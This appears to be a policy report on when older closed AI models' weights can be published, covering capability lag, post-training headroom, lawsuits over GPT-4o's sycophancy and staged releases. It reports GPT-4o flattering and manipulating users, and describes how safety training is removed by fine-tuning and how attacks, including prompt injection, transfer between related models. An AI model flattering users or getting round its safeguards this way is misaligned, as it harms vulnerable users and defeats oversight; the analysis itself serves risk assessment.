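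On a general science test with olympiad-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5%. The scores combine all three subjects, though, and solving written problems is quite different from helping somebody whose experiment has failed.

In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a specially trained version of the model roughly matched o3 on some biology tests and fell short on others. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights less than four months after it released o3. This suggests a lag of around four months for some written biology tasks and a longer one for others, but it is a single case from 2025 and relied on OpenAI's internal training methods. A developer with an old model that is strong in biology could not safely assume that the general lag applies, so it would have to test the model against current open-weight models.

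### Estimating when the public will match a model

A developer can make a rough forecast from two numbers. Let G be the closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, in points, and let r be the number of points that open-weight models gain each month. Then:

Months until a match = G ÷ r

Epoch AI's averages for early 2026 suggest a value for r, the number of points open-weight models gain each month. If a gap of 8 points corresponds to four months, r is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. If a company releases a closed model on January 1, 2027, with a lead of 8 points, an open-weight model should match it around May 1. If the lead were 12 points, it would do so around July 1. If open-weight models gained only 1 point a month, they would need until September 1 to make up 8 points and until January 2028 to make up 12.

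| Closed model's lead | At 2 points a month | At 1.33 points a month | At 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 8 points | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 12 points | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Two points a month is probably too fast, because the four-month lag counts statistical ties as catching up, while the 8-point gap is the raw difference in scores. Epoch AI's stricter six-month lag implies about 1.33 points a month. The scores of individual models suggest an even slower rate. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Measured from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8 in July 2025, the gain to Kimi K2.6 is less than 0.7 points a month.

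The actual time to catch up has varied. DeepSeek-V3 passed the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in about five weeks. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, stayed ahead for about seven months, until the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, about 4 points above Qwen3-235B. At 2 points a month, an open-weight model would have matched GPT-5 by October, but Kimi K2.5 still fell short in January 2026. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

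Since the scores are uncertain by several points, a rule that counts ties as matches would date some of these matches earlier. That may be good enough for planning, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights has reason to use the slower rates, because a tie may hide a small remaining lead. The developer can use the forecast only to decide when to start checking. Before publishing, it would still have to compare the models on the harmful tasks themselves, including how much others could improve the old model's performance by training it further.

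### The cost of running the matching model

A matching openly available model is an alternative only for people who can afford to run it. Using one through a hosting company is often cheap. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But anyone who wants to avoid a hosting company's monitoring has to run the model on machines they own or rent.

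Running the strongest models takes serious hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A model that size is out of reach for a teenager with a gaming computer, but the expense may not deter a criminal group with a valuable target. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

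The lag is longer for people with ordinary equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. That estimate is more than a year old, so the lag may no longer be that short. But it suggests that well-funded groups can have access to a capability several months before people with ordinary equipment do.

The size of the old closed model therefore matters too. If it also needs a data centre, publishing its weights gives little to anyone who can't run the open-weight model that matched it. But releasing a small closed model that runs on a gaming computer could still add danger after a much larger open-weight model has reached the same score, because many more people could run the smaller model.

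## Risks that do not fall with age

A developer that waits to release an old model until the public can download equally capable ones may still underestimate the risk, because other people may keep improving the old model after its release. Some harms also have little to do with how capable a model is. A model that has memorised private text, or that encourages a distressed person's delusions, doesn't become safe to publish because a stronger one is available.

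### How much an old model can still improve

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Anyone who has the weights can do more post-training later, with better methods. Headroom is the capability that others could still add through more post-training, better tools or more computation.

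Z.ai's GLM models show how much further post-training can improve a model after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and all of the newer model's gains came from post-training.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2 | 84.5 |
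| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete 869 attack tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Do long jobs on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with the same general recipe as before, but on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. AI agents built some of these workspaces, and a separate agent graded the model's attempts. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, as the news site Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws.

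If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed until August and then considered publishing it, a comparison with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, would have shown no uplift, because GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2. But someone who then gave GLM-5.2 the same further training that Z.ai did would have had a model that scored 54.4, about 22 points above Kimi K3.

Someone watching only general scores would have had little warning that GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score had more than doubled, because its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose only 7 points, to 60. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score fairly well without completing a serious attack. When the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on a target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so in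 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. Extra training that takes a model from partial to complete attacks could matter much more than the change in its score suggests.

An old model's room for improvement probably varies by skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models with the best results of post-trained models that used a similar amount of computation. The base models were close to those results on tests of knowledge, but well below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. GLM-5.3 fits this pattern, since its general knowledge scores stayed well behind those of the leading models. An old model may therefore have more room to improve at planning and problem-solving than at recalling facts, although its original post-training will have used some of it.

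More careful testing can find in advance some of the abilities that later training could bring out in an old model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally, from creation, which gives it an ability it could not reach before. A higher score after training doesn't by itself show which of these happened. If a tester gives an old model many attempts at a task, a rare success may reveal an ability that later training could elicit, but no number of attempts will reveal one that training would have to create.

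### Open models have headroom too

GLM-5.2 also shows why headroom may add less danger than it seems to. Z.ai had already published the model under the MIT licence, which lets people modify it freely. Anyone with enough money and skill could have trained it further the way Z.ai did, and could do the same with other open-weight models. Publishing an old closed model adds danger only if it would be better than the models already public after they were all improved to the same extent.

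The formula for uplift can include this. Let C₀ be the old model's current score and h its headroom, and let B₀ and k be the same quantities for the best open-weight model:

Uplift = max(0, (C₀ + h) − (B₀ + k))

Suppose the old model scores 50 and the open-weight model scores 55. If the same training adds 20 points to each, the scores become 70 and 75, and the uplift is still zero. But if it adds 30 points to the old model and 20 to the open-weight one, the scores become 80 and 75, and publishing the old model gives misusers 5 extra points.

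The old model could have more room to improve through further training if its base model is unusually strong, or if its developer did little post-training by current standards. The second possibility is a reason for caution with models from 2023 and 2024, whose developers had less experience training models to work through long tasks. But their base models are often weaker than those of newer open-weight models, which would limit how much further training could improve them.

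A developer can use its own later work to make a minimum estimate of how much an old model could still be improved. If the developer has since built a better model on the same base, outsiders might eventually bring the old one to that level. Few misusers could do this themselves with a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Even its most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick. But a well-funded group could do the training and share the result.

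### Removing the safeguards

Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which users can remove. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can be enough to do this. Users can also weaken it by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse.

Researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge instead of just refusing to share it. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods have tended to obscure the knowledge without removing it, and a little further training, even on unrelated examples, can bring it back. Evaluations can also make such defences look more durable than they are.

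Leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data works better, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Models trained this way resisted malicious fine-tuning much more strongly and did just as well on unrelated tasks. The defence is incomplete, because a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. If the developer of an old model did not filter its data, they would have to train a new model to add this protection.

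An old model's safeguards can be removed once its weights are open, but the same is true of other open-weight models, so this weakness alone does not give the old model a high marginal risk. A developer should still test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This testing matters most for large models, because removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability to them than to small ones.

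Publishing a model also makes its output harder to trace. A hosting company can add a watermark or other label to AI-generated pictures and text, but someone running the model privately can leave the label out. This could matter for an old model that is unusually good at imitating a person's voice, for example, even though newer models are better at mathematics.

### Attacks that carry over to newer models

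An attacker may use an old model's weights to attack a different model. With the weights, they can look for inputs that make the old model misbehave, then try those inputs on the developer's current products. They can do most of this work on their own machines, where the developer can't see it.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied attackers who have a public model but no access to the private, fine-tuned models companies have built from it. They developed attacks on several public models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The attacks worked best on versions of the public model they were developed on, and patterns inside that model helped predict which attacks would carry over. They used the same patterns to build a defence that made attacks carry over less while keeping the fine-tuned models useful.

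Attacks are much less likely to carry over between unrelated models than between related ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Attacks developed on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on a larger Qwen model roughly a quarter to a third of the time. They worked less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was only somewhat more vulnerable.

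A stronger open-weight model from another company therefore doesn't give an attacker the same advantage. Even if an OpenAI model is weaker than GLM-5.2 on every dangerous task, publishing it could help people attack any closely related products that OpenAI currently offers. OpenAI would know which products share a base with the old model, but outsiders often can't tell.

This risk does fall with time, but unlike the others, it falls when the developer replaces the old model's close relatives, which may happen long after rival models have become more capable. The evidence that attacks carry over is stronger for close relatives than for distant ones. Neither study shows how well attacks would carry over to a successor pretrained from scratch years later.

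Publishing an old model can also lead many companies to build products on it, and those products may all inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that such shared flaws can cause many systems to fail together.

### Memorised text and trade secrets

Language models memorise some passages of their training text, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat them. In a copyright lawsuit filed against OpenAI on December 27, 2023, The New York Times alleged that ChatGPT had produced text taken directly from its articles, according to Local News Matters, a Californian news site. The newspaper asked the court to order the destruction of ChatGPT, which would have forced OpenAI to delete models such as GPT-4 and their training data. The case was among the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft still pending in November 2026, according to the nonprofit Authors Alliance.

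OpenAI could obey such an order for a model that exists only on servers it controls. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, it could delete only its own copies. A developer facing copyright claims therefore has a reason to delay release that is unrelated to its model's capabilities. Publishing the weights would also make it easier for writers and publishers to search the model for their own work. That would improve accountability, but the developer might face many more claims.

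Private information poses a similar problem. If an old model has memorised somebody's home address or medical history, disclosing that information can still cause harm even when a stronger open-weight model trained on different data is available. The information may stay sensitive for decades. The developer is best placed to look for memorised information because it can compare the model's answers with the training data. But it can't try every possible question, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has memorised nothing private.

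Trade secrets usually lose value faster. Anyone who has a model's weights can see much of its design, such as the number and size of its layers. Competitors may already have discovered the same design, which makes the secret less valuable. But if the developer still uses the design in its latest products, publishing the old model could reveal part of how they work. This is a commercial reason to keep a model closed, and the developer should not present it as a safety reason.

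### GPT-4o and harm from a model's behaviour

GPT-4o is one of the easier closed models to consider publishing if judged by general capability, but many of the complaints about it concern sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and withdrew it within days, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that records corporate incidents. OpenAI described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a blog post quoted in Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*.

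On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. More suits followed, and a San Francisco court is handling many of them together. These include claims of negligence and deception over GPT-4o's design, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs.

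Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate suits on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. Besides GPT-4o, the suits cover the collection of children's data and the conduct of AI agents.

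When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave low use as its reason, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and said newer models offered more control over personality, but it did not mention the lawsuits. OpenAI left the model in the API, so the retirement is only weak evidence that the company thought it was too dangerous to use.

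Many users wanted GPT-4o back. One petition to restore it gathered roughly 21,000 signatures. Another, *Save GPT-4o*, asked OpenAI to publish the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. It disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users had no access to the older model. The #keep4o community, a user campaign, demanded both renewed access in ChatGPT and public weights for a text-only version. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reported that a petition on behalf of neurodivergent users had 1,234 signatures on February 14.

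Some users value the same warmth that the lawsuits describe as dangerous. To measure the added harm of publishing GPT-4o, a developer would have to compare it with other models that people use for companionship. Hacking or biology tests would be almost useless for this. Some users are already building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). If those substitutes are just as sycophantic, publishing the original might add little harm. But GPT-4o already has a devoted following, and its release could attract people who would never have set up a substitute.

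Some of the alleged harms are closer to ordinary misuse. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Many newer models could write such reports, so the usual comparison with them works reasonably well for that part of the harm, but less well for her claim that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions.

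### What would contain these risks

A developer can keep an old model on its own servers, publish the weights under a research-only licence, or test the model before deciding. Each option reduces some of these risks much more than others.

| Risk | Hosted access | Research-only licence on public weights | Test before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Mostly contains it, if the developer limits fine-tuning | Does not contain it | Finds what current methods can add |
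| Removal of safeguards | Mostly contains it, though users may still trick the model | Does not contain it | Measures the danger without reducing it |
| Attacks on newer relatives | Makes them harder to develop | Does not contain it | Can reveal attacks that work on current products |
| Memorised text | Filters can block some of it | Offers little protection | Finds some of it |
| Trade secrets | Protects most of them | Deters some companies | Does not protect them |
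| Harmful behaviour | Lets the developer intervene | Does not contain it | Finds some of it, especially in long conversations |

A licence mainly influences people and companies that expect someone to enforce it. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3's licence requires a business that sells access to AI models to pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially if the business and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. That could influence a large cloud company, but an anonymous criminal can ignore it. A research-only licence for GPT-4o, strictly applied, would forbid the personal conversations that many of its supporters miss, and OpenAI would have no practical way to stop those conversations on private computers.

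Testing is more useful, provided it covers more than the model's current abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on explaining how its assessments account for later gains from post-training. The developer prepares its test model using tools that attackers could have today. It mentions that automated AI research might produce further improvements, but gives little detail on how its tests allow for them. A tester could train an old model with the newest methods, try attacks that work on it against the developer's current products, and hold conversations with it that last for weeks. This would cover much more than repeating the tests from the model's launch.

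Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous does not go away just because the model gets older. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Better tests might settle that question, or an equally capable open-weight model might make the answer less important.

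Hosted access gives a developer the most ways to respond. OpenAI was able to withdraw the April 2025 update for everyone, and it has since introduced a system in ChatGPT that tries to identify users under 18. A court could also order changes to a hosted model. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls GPT-4o a defective product and asks for such an order to safeguard other users. But hosting protects people only if the developer uses its control well. OpenAI was hosting GPT-4o throughout the period of the alleged harms.

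## What the waiting period is for

Keeping a model closed usually delays the misuse of its abilities without preventing it, because open-weight models eventually catch up. The delay spares people some harm in the meantime, but any lasting benefit depends on how defenders use it. If software companies, hospitals and governments fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, the same capability will do less damage once everyone has it.

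### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, starts from the observation that training the best model of the day costs more and more, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of this fall. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

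If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, then:

Cost after t years = starting cost ÷ 10^(t/2)

If the cost of a capability fell tenfold every two years, one that cost $100 million at first would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. One company's claim about one model is weak evidence for that rate, but a slower rate would only push the dates back.

Toner uses this to separate two kinds of control. A frontier target covers whichever models are currently the most capable. A fixed-capability target covers any model that can do a certain thing, such as help a novice hack a power grid. Export controls on chips suit a frontier target because they can slow the building of data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner compares enforcing a fixed-capability target to controlling nuclear weapons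 if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

A rule about the frontier stops applying to a model when better ones replace it, but a rule about a fixed capability keeps applying because the old model can still do what it could do at launch. As training costs fall, more developers can reach that capability each year, and the rule covers them too. Publishing the old model's weights would spread the capability immediately instead of over several years, because anyone could then have it for the price of running the model.

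### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads, rather than trying to control the capability indefinitely. She calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that a capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by spotting the danger sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

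Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, so she offers her examples of defensive work as a sketch. Much of this work doesn't involve AI. In cybersecurity, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, and companies could build the best new models into defensive software before attackers have similar ones. In biosecurity, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

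Bernardi and colleagues call such work adaptation. It reduces the harm from a capability without changing who has it, as sea walls reduce the harm from a warmer climate without cooling it. They classify adaptations by which stage of an attack they interrupt. The table applies this scheme to attacks on infrastructure, which they discuss, and to Toner's biosecurity measures.

| Purpose | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
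|---|---|---|
| Avoid the attempt | International agreements on prosecuting attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend against it | AI tools that strengthen cyber defence | Vaccines that work against many pathogens |
| Remedy the damage | Spare capacity and rapid repair plans | Disease monitoring and stocks of masks |

Bernardi and colleagues add that such work could let a society publish models it would otherwise have to restrict.

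Toner does not promise that this will work. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and infrastructure operators may find it extremely hard to change their practices. Her argument also leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. Although people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than they are.

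### The case for lasting non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 for keeping catastrophically dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. Advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or shut down critical infrastructure. Enough people want to do such things that some will try, today's defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. If all of that is true, keeping such AI from them looks like the only dependable protection.

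The proposal includes three measures against terrorists and other rogue actors: tracking where advanced chips are, guarding the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. It deals with rivalry between great powers separately, through deterrence.

Limiting the number of groups able to try to start a pandemic is valuable even when defences are good. Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts. If ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred groups, it is 63%, and defences would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts to bring it below 1%.

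Toner accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. She expects permanent control to become more intrusive every year and to fail anyway. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue similarly in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most and depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a society that had prepared no other defenses.

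A supporter of non-proliferation could point out that open-weight models catch up within months partly because governments let companies publish them, but preventing that would take much stricter controls. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that real enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even hosted access to capable models, with governments licensing releases. Enforcement would also need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

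In practice the two camps often want the same things. Toner reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two, better protection against theft, and time for defenders to prepare, which is much the same as what she wants. They disagree about how the delay ends. Toner assumes that a dangerous capability will spread and wants society to be ready for it, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep some capabilities from ever reaching malicious actors. On their view, a model that could help a novice start a pandemic should stay closed however old it is.

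Toner's argument from falling costs is a strong reason to think that control will eventually fail. It doesn't show that defences will be ready by then, and for the worst biological threats that is the more important question.

### How the burden of control grows

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) turns the falling-cost argument into an economic model. Each actor weighs what a capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors want the capability as the cost falls. The authorities will tolerate access for some of them, but demand outgrows that number, and the rest have to be kept out. Control fails if keeping them out takes more effort than the authorities can sustain.

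As an example with invented numbers, suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep one group from getting the capability, and the government has $100 million a year to spend.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Groups that want it | Groups allowed to have it | Groups to keep out | Yearly cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 8 | 2 | $2 million |
| 2 | $10 million | 60 | 20 | 40 | $40 million |
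| 4 | $1 million | 500 | 50 | 450 | $450 million |

The government can sustain its policy in year 2 but not in year 4, even though it has not relaxed any rules. Sytsma likewise finds that controls can weaken while policy stays the same.

Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability. In Sytsma's model, they mainly affect actors for whom the capability was barely worth the price, and they delay its spread for a limited time. The delay is longer if the cost of enforcement rises only slightly as the number of actors grows. If the government in the example could keep each group out for $100,000, year 4 would cost $45 million, which it could afford. It would still run out of money later if demand kept growing.

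Sytsma concludes that control fails only when three conditions hold at once. Policy can influence two of them, so a government can delay failure by preventing either one. He recommends using the extra time to control the other inputs an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown had already suggested controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis for the same reason in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

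### What defenders did with seven months

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a real-world test of whether defenders can use a delay. On April 7, 2026, the company began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The project started with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Fasano and colleagues report that it helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

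The browser Firefox is the clearest success. Its chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that one April release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos (quoted in Willison 2026). He warned other teams that they might have to put everything else aside to do the same. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the company's much-improved techniques for directing them and filtering out useless results. A defender with the model but without those techniques would probably have fixed far fewer vulnerabilities.

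Elsewhere, finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws it has found in open-source software, which small teams often maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the record by early November, with only 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some reports also waste the maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

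The actual number of fixes is certainly higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products. The Firefox release alone contained more fixes than the whole public record. Still, the record suggests many maintainers lack the people to check and fix the flaws the model finds. Another seven months of restricted access wouldn't solve that problem, though paying for more maintainers might.

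A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Technical teams often have to test a patch and shut systems down to install it, the article notes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) trace GLM-5.3's success against Firefox to the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. A hospital or power company that can't easily restart its machines is likely to take much longer to install a fix.

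Biological defences are slower still. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first authorisations still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That is longer than most recent estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models. Researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades. Screening DNA orders could start sooner, but it needs rules that suppliers in many countries follow.

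Attackers in biology face delays too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these attackers need materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Defenders can still restrict some of these after a capable model is public. A hacker may need little more than the model and a computer, so software defenders have fewer other ways to prevent attacks once their head start ends.

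Governments have been slow to pay for either kind of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together, while the executive can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. A restriction may therefore look like a substitute for the defences it was supposed to allow time to build.

### When a longer delay helps

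Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. Selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes it after a set time. The head start works if the defenders put their protection in place before the developer publishes and before capable attackers find a substitute elsewhere:

Chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

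Here τ is the length of the head start in years. The rate μ is 1 divided by the average number of years defenders need, and λ is the corresponding rate for attackers seeking a substitute. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish before attackers. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

The table assumes that attackers need six months on average, so λ is 2.

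| Average time defenders need | Six-month head start | Twelve-month head start | No publication at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 months | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 year | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 years | 14% | 18% | 20% |

If defenders need two years, they have only a 20% chance even if the developer never publishes. If they needed only one year, a head start of just six months would give them a 26% chance. Slowing attackers down so that they need a year instead of six months would also help, giving defenders who need two years a 33% chance without publication.

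The real odds for slow projects are probably worse than the formula's estimate, because it treats completion as equally likely at any moment. Under that assumption, some two-year projects finish in the first few weeks. A vaccine programme or a new power-grid control system would not finish that quickly. Commey's model also doesn't account for failed fixes or for leaks by the selected defenders.

Withholding a model can put some defenders at a disadvantage. A well-funded criminal group may steal the model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital waits for an affordable product. In Commey's illustrative baseline, capable attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After one year, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Publishing the model then would give more new capability to the defenders than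 to the capable attackers, if it is equally useful to both. But it would also help casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, and they could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

Commey compared release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under controlled access was best in 18% of them, but that share ranged from 8% to 32% when he narrowed or widened the assumptions. Developers can't use these results to choose a policy, but they can use them to see what they would need to measure.

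For an ageing model, it is useful to estimate how soon attackers will have an equivalent and which defences people will complete before then. Another year of restriction may be well justified if hospitals are replacing vulnerable systems or laboratories are introducing DNA screening. If nobody is doing that work, the extra year only postpones the harm and keeps the model from defenders who could have used it.

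## How developers have opened models in stages or after replacement

Developers have differed in how they use the time before opening a model. OpenAI spent nine months in 2019 studying GPT-2 with outside partners before publishing the full model, while Z.ai waited two weeks before opening GLM-5.3. Elon Musk's company xAI has timed the opening of its older models to follow its product launches.

### GPT-2 in 2019

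On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. The company published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same model. It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months.

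OpenAI had no plan for publishing the larger versions of GPT-2 until May, when it adopted a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
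| August | 774 million | Useful applications and no misuse found so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little more convincing than the August version |

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each model size produced coherent text, how soon others might publish an equivalent, what misuse had appeared, and how much people wanted to use the model for good purposes. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the full model. This was already an argument about marginal risk, since it depended on what other groups could build. But OpenAI didn't say how it weighted these factors or what finding would have ruled out a release.

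Four universities and institutes studied the unpublished versions in the meantime. Some received the model under a non-commercial contract, and others could generate text through a secure interface (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The contract required partners to send OpenAI a progress report every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms.

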